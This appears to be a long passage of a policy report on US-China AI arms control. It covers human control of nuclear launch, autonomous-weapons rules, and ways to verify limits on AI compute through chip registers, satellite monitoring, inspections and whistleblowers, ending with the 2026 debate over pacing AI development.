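The two countries could agree on the statement because it required so little of them. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human involved, and the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to hand control of its arsenal to software. Neither country had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. A leader who keeps control of his own missiles is also safer even if his rival does not. That makes human control easier to agree on than restraint in a stag hunt, where a side that holds back alone ends up worse off.

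One exception is a country that expects to lose its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that a small crew in a bunker could still order retaliation if Moscow was destroyed. China might be tempted to build something similar, because its arsenal is much smaller than the American one. In 2023 the Pentagon estimated that China had about 500 operational warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030.

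The commitment also doesn't cover most of what happens before and after the decision. AI may interpret the radar signals, judge whether an attack is real and recommend a response, as long as a human makes the final choice. The Pentagon's 2022 policy went further and required a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" a president's decision as well as carrying it out. BusinessLIVE cites a Pentagon forecast that China will keep many of its nuclear weapons at higher readiness by 2030. The gap could then matter more, because there would be less time to check a warning.

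The statement also leaves a gap on delivery systems. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean without a crew. A human could decide to launch such a weapon, then lose contact with it for days while the crisis changed. A leader could also approve a response in advance and let software decide when the conditions had been met. It is unclear from the statement whether that would count as human control.

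The Trump administration and Beijing do not appear to have jointly reaffirmed the 2024 wording. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the nuclear commitment from their September 2026 summit was that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon. After the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi's wish that AI "always remains under human control", but did not mention weapons.

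Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration the same day, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It commits the three countries to a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI. The American half of the 2024 commitment has some domestic support. Congress stated in the defence act of December 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. This is a statement of American policy, so it gives China no rights.

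The new nuclear dialogue would be an obvious place to repeat the promise and extend it to early warning. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that Washington also wants China in a successor to New START, the treaty that capped deployed American and Russian strategic weapons until it expired in February. Beijing has resisted that, and Global Times calls three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger. A rule on AI would not limit how many warheads China could build, so Beijing has less reason to refuse it.

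### Where the two governments stand on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each strike. Developers must test the weapons realistically, and senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use. Some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as those that protect ships from incoming missiles, are exempt from this review.

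In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 governments have endorsed. They agreed to test systems thoroughly, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding, and China has not endorsed it.

China has supported a ban on what it calls "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it applied the term only to weapons that are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what humans expect. A drone that hunts people by itself but accepts an order to return would not qualify. Few armies would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so China could accept such a ban without giving up much.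 In 2018 Chinese diplomats also said they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development.

The two countries have not taken consistent positions in international forums either.

| Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, The Hague, February 2023: call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Voted for | Abstained |
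| Military AI summit, Seoul, September 2024: blueprint for action | Endorsed | Declined |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026: list of principles | Declined | Declined |

None of these texts was binding. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The United States had supported most earlier statements, so its refusal to sign was the larger change. It had also voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2025.

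The most important UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted them to reach a binding agreement by the end of the year. Instead they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

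The Red Cross called this a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Support for binding rules was narrower in Geneva, judging by the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention's members decide by consensus, so neither the United States nor China blocked the new mandate, but either could still block a treaty when the two years are over.

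The United States and China agree on more than their votes suggest. Both accept autonomous weapons, and both say humans should be able to stop them. They could probably agree that every such weapon needs a way to call it off. That rule would be weakest in a war, when the enemy would be jamming the radio link that carries the order to stop.

### Why human control is harder to check than a missile

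Under New START, the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines, each country told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. A missile takes years to build, and its owner can't quickly turn it into something else.

A rule about human control limits what a weapon does rather than how many a country has. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack by itself, depending on its software. Even if an inspector saw it wait for approval, its owner could later remove that step from a thousand drones at once with a software update. Inspecting the code would help only if the inspector could be sure that the drone still used it in combat, and no army wants a rival to study its targeting software.

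Watching an attack doesn't settle whether a human controlled it either. Anews notes that public information often doesn't reveal how much humans were involved in a particular strike. If a drone keeps choosing targets after its radio link fails, that is good evidence of autonomy, but an observer would have to know that the link had failed. A person may also have approved the attack without having time to understand what the screen showed, which would satisfy a rule requiring approval but defeat its purpose.

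The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. An army would record each attack, including what the operator saw and did, and give an outside body a digital fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint is a short code that doesn't reveal what the record says, but it won't match if anyone changes the record. After a disputed attack, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the fingerprint. This would stop an army from changing the record afterwards to invent a human decision. It wouldn't catch an army that created false records at the time or left some attacks out.

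A country could break a limit on autonomous weapons with a few lines of code, using equipment that is legal. Limits on training frontier models raise a different problem, because large training runs need a great deal of equipment.

### What could work without inspections

Rules for encounters between uncrewed vehicles look the most promising, because each side can see whether the other obeys them. In December 2016, the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. Nobody was hurt, but an armed vehicle that resisted capture could have started a fight. The two countries have had rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft since 2014, but they mainly assume a crew can see signals and answer the radio.

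New rules could set minimum distances and require uncrewed vessels to give a recognisable signal and have a contact on shore who can take control. They could also forbid an uncrewed vehicle from firing just because another had pointed a radar at it. Radar tracks and video would show most violations without revealing any software. The rules could go in a planned memorandum between the two governments on preventing military crises. China's Foreign Ministry announced in September that they would sign it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though the ministry gave few details.

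Bans on certain targets can also work without trust or inspections. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, even in years when they were fighting. An attack on a listed site would be obvious, and it would hardly matter whether a human or a machine had chosen the target.

The United States and China could similarly agree to keep autonomous weapons and hacking agents away from nuclear command systems. A missile strike on an early-warning radar would be easy to recognise, but a network break-in would be harder to trace. Countries also may not want to reveal which networks they most need to protect. Some networks and missile bases serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attacker could claim it was targeting only the conventional ones.

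Shared test standards would restrain the two militaries less but would be easy to accept. The militaries could compare how they test whether a drone mistakes civilians for soldiers, or what it does when it loses contact with its operator. They could describe their methods without sharing the results, which is also why civilian safety tests are fairly safe to discuss. Each side has reason to care, since a drone that misidentifies targets may attack friendly troops.

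Public declarations are the weakest of these measures, because a government can make one and ignore it. They still have some value if they include orders to the armed forces. The Pentagon has published Directive 3000.09, so Chinese planners know which weapons need senior approval. Beijing has not published an equally detailed rule. If it did, American officials would know what Chinese commanders were supposed to do, and a Chinese officer would have grounds to refuse an order that broke the rule.

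### Budgets and doctrine

Graylin and Triolo's first recommendation was that governments stop treating AI primarily as a military asset. Judged by spending alone, the United States already meets it. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, about 2 per cent of what four American technology companies planned to invest that year. Washington could therefore claim to follow the recommendation while its armed forces used more AI every year.

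American doctrine favours faster military adoption of AI. In a strategy issued in January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Soon afterwards the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, because the company would not allow its models to control fully autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. On 30 September, seven weeks before Shenzhen, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. If Trump had really promised Xi that humans would take part in every military decision, the new command would have to operate with much less autonomy than its name suggests.

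China is harder to assess because it publishes no figure for military AI spending, only a total defence budget of about 1.9 trillion yuan ($275 billion) in 2026. Its doctrine is clearer. Chinese strategists expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps armies sense, decide and act faster than their enemies. At the Communist Party congress in 2022, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". The army showed many of the results at a parade in September 2025, including uncrewed aircraft and submarines.

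Bessent argued that keeping humans involved has "nothing to do with competition". That is roughly true of nuclear launch, where neither leader gains by giving up control. It is much less true of drones, because an army can act faster by removing the human. A promise limited to "major" operations avoids this conflict only by leaving most uses of autonomous weapons unrestricted. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two stricter bills to preserve human accountability and protect soldiers' skills as AI spreads through the armed forces, but neither has passed.

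## Could each side check that the other is holding back?

A government that secretly broke a limit on training frontier models would leave more evidence than an army that changed the software in its drones, because training takes so much equipment. Inspectors would have to look for different things depending on what the agreement limits.

| Possible limit | What an inspector would have to observe |
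|---|---|
| Number of chips | Every advanced chip the country owns, including any it did not declare |
| Size of training runs | Which chips worked on each run, and for how long |
| Uses of a data centre, such as running old models but not training new ones | What the chips are doing from month to month |
| Release of models without safety tests | That the tests were genuine, and that the company released the model it tested |

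Counting chips is the simplest of these tasks. The other limits also require inspectors to know what the chips did. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that this mostly means establishing which models, data and code the other country really used. Inspectors would have to check that declared computing is what its owner claims and that the country has no large amount of undeclared computing.

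Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement would fail first at finding undeclared chips. (GPUs are the chips used to train most AI models.) If inspectors can't find hidden chips, they can monitor only the computing that a country chooses to show them.

### How many chips would a cheat need?

Researchers often measure computing power in H100s, an Nvidia chip that can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume they average 40 per cent of that speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, roughly Epoch's estimate for training GPT-4. They would need about four years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

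| H100s | Power needed | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 3 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10 months | 24 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 1 month | 2.4 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 3 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 9 days | 5 months |

Proposed treaties differ widely in how large a training run they would allow. Of the four limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and the two loosest allow up to 10^27. A violator could exceed the strictest limit in a month with 1,000 chips, but would need 100,000 chips for more than nine months to exceed the loosest.

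A fixed limit would also weaken as methods improve. Epoch has estimated that the computing needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continues, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 1.9 × 10^25 in three years, and 10,000 chips that would now need four years to train it will need less than two months. To keep blocking the same ability, the limit would have to fall at the same rate, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Progress might slow under an agreement, since testing new methods also takes computing, but nobody knows by how much.

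### Tracing chips from the factory

A chip register would list every advanced AI chip from the day it left the factory. This is feasible because few companies can make these chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, using ASML's machines, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors at these plants could record each chip's serial number. Buyers would then have to report where they installed the chip and whether they later sold it.

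*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for this kind of monitoring, proposed random checks on the register. Inspectors would pick serial numbers and ask the owner to produce those chips, which an owner who had secretly sold them could not do. The register would reveal how many chips each company or ministry held, which armed forces might want to keep secret, but nothing about anyone's models.

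No register covers all the world's AI chips, but much of the information for one already exists. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has matched 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and that about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million are in China. They think further work could trace most of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unexplained. A million H100s in one place could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in two weeks, though many of the unexplained chips probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide.

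Chips already sold would be the hardest to register. When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands, many without the security features his design needs. He expected these to matter less as newer chips replaced them. There are now millions of chips, and each year of delay adds many more that inspectors would have to find later.

China also makes some of its own AI chips, so inspectors would have to work in Chinese factories too. Koopmanschap and Barten think factories for frontier chips are too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today. Under the system they describe, any known factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop production.

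Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can't make the chip seem closer by delaying the reply, because a delay only makes it seem farther away. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the chip could do the timing itself and report only that it was inside a permitted area. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted it could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

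### Finding data centres from outside

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission and without exposing trade secrets, usually by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines to remove about 10 megawatts of heat, and these would look out of place on an ordinary building of the same size. Smaller sites are harder to identify, because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

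Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2025 test of software that recognises data centres. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They therefore treat a site with 10,000 chips as roughly the smallest that satellites can find reliably, but acknowledge that this figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data centre uses about as much power at night as during the day. But so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories, and inspectors would need the local power company to hand over its records.

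Satellites are particularly good at tracking construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites, one in Memphis and one in the United Arab Emirates, with what their owners had announced. Estimating how many chips are inside is harder. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut its estimate for a Huawei site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, from the equivalent of 89,000 H100 chips to 81,000. That correction hardly matters to a treaty that limits only the largest training runs, but the equivalent of 8,000 H100s is nearly enough computing power to train GPT-4 in three months.

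These methods work best when the owner isn't trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner actively concealed them, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site could also house the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions, and that satellites would probably be good at spotting the construction. A secret site of that size could finish a Grok 4-sized run in five months, so finding it a year later would be too late to stop the violation.

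### Going inside

Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Both worked at MIRI, which has an interest in showing that verification is possible. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as "currently deployable". The main drawback of inspection is the labour it requires, and visits alone can't show what happens between them.

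Visitors might learn how a company designs its data centres, and a spy among them might try to steal a model. Shavit suggests that a cautious owner could send selected servers, with their storage removed, to a neutral site for inspection.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a country uses 1 per cent of its declared chips for a banned training run, and an inspector can recognise such a chip by examining it. Checking 300 randomly chosen chips would expose the cheating with about 95 per cent probability, because the chance that none of them was used in the run is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

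This number hardly changes with the size of the stock, but 1 per cent of a larger stock is more chips. In a country with ten million chips, 1 per cent is 100,000. To have the same chance of catching a training run that used only 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 3,000. Sampling also can't find chips that aren't on the list, so a country could pass every check while training a banned model on unlisted chips somewhere else.

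Inspectors can restrict the use of chips for large training runs without seeing any code. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart describe a limit on how fast data can leave each group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still serve customers but couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. The limit works better against initial training than against later stages, in which the model learns partly from answers it has generated, because generating those answers looks much like serving customers.

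A complete shutdown is even easier to check. If inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, its owner can cut the power, and the inspectors can confirm that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort that makes control of known sites reliable. The extra technology is needed mainly to let useful work continue.

### Checking what the chips did

Shavit's design shows how inspectors might check a training run without reading the developer's secrets.

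1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the piece of the model in its memory and stores a digital fingerprint of it.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer which run each one came from.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats a small part of the run from the developer's record and checks that the result matches.

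To hide a forbidden model, a developer would need to invent a false training record that led to the same weights. Shavit thinks this would be very difficult but does not prove it. Checking is complicated in practice because identical training runs don't always give identical results, and a chip may be modelling the climate instead of training AI. A skilled attacker who has the chip can also interfere with its software, but this usually leaves physical damage that inspectors could see.

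His formula shows how many chips they would have to examine. If a fraction q of all chips carry incriminating fingerprints, catching at least one with probability p takes

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

randomly chosen chips. Suppose the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and someone performs 10^25 forbidden FLOP in 30 days. That takes about 1,270 chips. If each chip stores a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of these will have at least one, so q is about 0.012 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of success, inspectors must examine about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year.

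Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so the work would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 in 2021. By the same formula, catching a violation of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 4,600 checks a year, or five inspectors. So if the agreement limits only the largest runs, finding enough inspectors would be much easier than getting suitable software onto the chips.

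Inspectors could also compare the work they have confirmed with the most that a data centre could have done. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours of computing. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of that, the remaining 5 per cent is enough for a run of about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would break a limit of 10^24 but not one of 10^25.

All of this requires a place to repeat the training. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard together. The developer would send in its data encrypted, and the centre would release only the verdict. Scher and Thiergart call computing that both sides trust "a tall order", and the two countries have not built any.

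### Devices on and around the chip

Some leading chips already have confidential computing, which lets them process data without showing it to the machine's owner. Adding new monitoring features would take several years, since chipmakers would have to design them and then sell enough new chips to matter. Neither government could be sure what else a chip contained, because nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied existed. Beijing would probably be at least as suspicious of an American chip designed to monitor China.

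Separate devices would be easier to trust. They could record the data passing between chips, or measure how much power the chips use. They also don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could make them together in older factories. Harack and colleagues think that governments could design, build and install simple versions in as little as several months of concentrated effort. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years just to design and test a more ambitious device, which would sit in a sealed case with the chip and might destroy the chip if anyone tampered.

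*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring only the connection between a whole group of chips and the outside world. This takes far less equipment than monitoring each chip, and gives inspectors raw evidence to compare with the owner's declarations. The proposal does not address undeclared chips.

Dodge and Hochberg object that "proprietary technological models make effective verification impossible". Companies would certainly refuse to let a rival government read their models, but counting chips doesn't require that, and the neutral data centre is meant to avoid it. The objection is stronger against methods that have only been proposed, because a company that doubted they would protect its models would have good reason to refuse.

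Rules on safety testing depend heavily on confidential computing, which would let inspectors test a developer's model without either party seeing the other's data. The developer would also give inspectors a fingerprint of the model, so that they could check that the model on sale was the one they had tested. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this system soon but warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Even a secure procedure would only show that the model had passed the tests. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations scientific brief, says that developers can't yet reliably verify a model's inner workings to anyone else.

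### Whistleblowers and spies

A secret training project needs engineers, builders and managers, any of whom might expose it. Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues recommend depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. These can reveal any kind of violation, including a hidden site, and governments could use them with little preparation.

Suppose 500 people know about a project and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year. If they act independently, there is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one of them exposes it that year. With 50 people, the chance is about 22 per cent. These figures may be too high, because a government would choose loyal people for secret work and punish anyone who talked.

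Whistleblowers can reveal trade secrets as well as violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest programmes that accept only private reports about possible violations. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but they may be unable to show it without exposing the source. Harack and colleagues think methods that rely on people are too uncertain to support an agreement on their own and should be used alongside technical ones.

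### Lessons from missiles and uranium

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 ground-launched missiles. Each country listed its missiles and the places it kept them. Inspectors checked the lists and watched the missiles being destroyed. For 13 years, they could also visit the listed sites at short notice.

Inspectors also lived outside one missile factory in each country. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one. American inspectors waited at the gate, measured what came out, and could X-ray part of a sealed missile container, but they did not enter the factory. Recording the traffic that leaves a data centre would work similarly, because inspectors would monitor what comes out without seeing most of the secrets inside.

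The INF Treaty was easier to check because it completely banned the missiles it covered. Any such missile that inspectors found after the deadline was a violation, so they didn't need to count how many each side had. Similarly, a shutdown of data centres would be easier to check than a limit on what they do.

The treaty's inspectors could visit only listed sites. In 1990, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria were found to have Soviet-made SS-23 missiles that Moscow had not declared. Moscow said it had transferred them before signing the treaty. The inspectors had not found them, and inspectors who checked only declared data centres would likewise miss undeclared chips kept elsewhere. Washington had at first wanted the right to inspect almost anywhere, but backed down partly because it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own secret facilities.

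Earlier arms control agreements relied heavily on satellites for verification. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, partly because satellites could count silos but not missiles in storage. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. An AI agreement could similarly limit large data centres, which satellites can see, and forbid disguising them. A disguised data centre would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have to show what its chips had done.

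Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each of the agency's methods as a possible template for AI. Registers of chips are a fairly close equivalent to accounting for nuclear material at declared sites. But the IAEA can also find tiny particles of uranium on a wall long after enrichment, whereas a chip that has trained a banned model carries no such trace unless it stored a record at the time.

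### Where every method struggles

Some gaps would remain even if all these methods worked. If several smaller data centres can train a model together over long distances, each may be too small to attract attention. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training this way will become almost as efficient as using a single site, so they want rules that cover small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than looking for buildings, partly because training could be spread across sites.

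Research that needs little computing is even harder to check. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* imagines an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. In an online discussion of the plan, one critic objected that researchers might discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another participant replied that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. If so, a limit on computing would slow most of that progress, but inspectors couldn't see the research behind the other 10 per cent. If both governments learned of such an efficient method, each could use it without the other knowing.

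Armed forces are likely to keep some sites closed to inspectors. An agreement could allow each country a small number of uninspected chips, provided the register showed that no more had gone into these sites. With 1,000 H100s, a GPT-4-sized training run would take more than two years. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, after two years the same model will take about three months to train, so the allowance would have to keep shrinking. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to build civilian data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing the equipment.

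### Which limits could they check, and when?

Harack and colleagues judge that governments can't yet verify detailed rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. That estimate depends on political support and on technology that has hardly been used outside the laboratory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which experts try to cheat a trial system. A year later, Baker and colleagues wrote that developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. The Institute for Progress recommends prize competitions and a first fully verifiable data centre, which also suggests that the work is at an early stage.

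Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that governments could move as fast as the AI 2040 plan requires. The plan calls for declaring and monitoring about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing within roughly three years, but by its own assessment much of the core work has not started or is behind schedule. Even 99 per cent may not be enough. If the world has 20.2 million chips, the remaining 1 per cent is about 200,000, and anyone who held them all could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about ten weeks.

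Friedman also argues that verification could not replace trust, because the two countries would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. But he accepts that large data centres and chip production are fairly easy to observe, and he would start with narrow promises and limited inspections.

| Restraint | When each side could check it | Main remaining gap |
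|---|---|---|
| No construction of new large data centres | Now, by satellite | Small or disguised sites |
| Shutdown of declared data centres | Now, if inspectors can enter | Undeclared chips |
| Limit on chips at declared sites | Now, if inspectors can enter | Undeclared chips |
| Registration of all new AI chips | Soon, if every chipmaker takes part | Chips sold earlier |
| Limit on the size of training runs at declared sites | Within about five years of serious work | Tampering by a determined state |
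| Safety tests before release | Partly within the same period | Dangers that the tests miss |
| No secret training on a few thousand chips | No known reliable method | Depends on informers and spies |
| No research into more efficient algorithms | No known method | Needs little equipment |
| No military use of a permitted model | No known method | Looks like civilian use from outside |

Most of the limits that the two countries could check now are blunt. A ban on new large data centres would restrict hospitals and search engines along with frontier developers. A limit on training runs would be much less disruptive, but checking it would require devices and a neutral data centre that the two countries haven't built. They could begin work on the devices and the data centre before agreeing to any limit.

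## What deal could both governments accept?

Even if inspectors could see every chip in both countries, negotiators would still have to agree on how large a lead the United States keeps, who gets access to whose research, and who sets the limits. This is Friedman's main objection to the AI 2040 plan. He accepts that both governments could fear uncontrolled AI, but says a shared danger doesn't settle a dispute over relative power. Beijing would like terms that gave Chinese companies American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would probably refuse them for that reason. If the terms instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see them as containment.

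The Cold War example also has a different meaning in Beijing. In the Townhall opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the American author recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed over ten years after the Cuban missile crisis to work toward coordination on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

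### How much lead is safety worth?

A simple model shows when acceptable terms exist. Let U be the lead, in months, that American officials expect to have in three years without a deal, and let C be the American lead that Chinese officials expect. Let a and b be the months of lead that Washington and Beijing would each give up to avoid the dangers of an all-out race. Washington accepts any deal that leaves it at least U − a months ahead. Beijing accepts any deal that leaves the United States at most C + b months ahead. Some deal satisfies both only if

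U − C ≤ a + b.

Suppose that, without a deal, the US government expects an American lead of 12 months and the Chinese government expects an American lead of 2 months. If each would give up 3 months for safety, no terms satisfy both. If each would give up 6, they could agree on any American lead between 6 and 8 months. Better verification would help each side trust the other to keep to those terms, but it can't help much if they disagree this widely about how the race will go without a deal.

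Many people in Washington would give up very little of America's AI lead. Qian thinks this is partly because they overrate China's other strengths. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the chips it lacks. Chinese researchers also aren't leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

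Beijing may be just as unwilling. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. The October Global Times commentary *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* supports "reciprocal constraints" but insists that China will not give up its right to develop advanced technology. That position leaves room for a temporary limit, but not for a deal that keeps China in second place permanently.

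The choice of measure can also favour one side. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI proposed in November to pace development by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it mainly tracks pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training's share of computing at OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026. A limit on perplexity could therefore miss most of the work, and Beijing would have to accept an American company's measure as the limit on what Chinese laboratories may build.

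### The pacing debate of 2026

The American debate about slowing down began inside AI companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI development might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

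Dario Amodei's September essay went further, proposing three escalating steps, beginning with independent evaluators who would have the same kind of access as a company's own employees. But he insisted that democracies keep their lead and slow down by no more than that lead allows. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

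Companies may need the US government's help to slow down together. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which American antitrust law forbids. Existing exemptions give only partial protection.

That help did not come. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and CBS News later quoted him as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Qi reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, urged both governments to discuss pacing at their September talks, but the published results covered only an exchange of views and the incident channel.

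Since October, positions have changed mostly outside the White House. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed "globalist regulation" and anything that would "stifle" the technology, VOA reports. Days later, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

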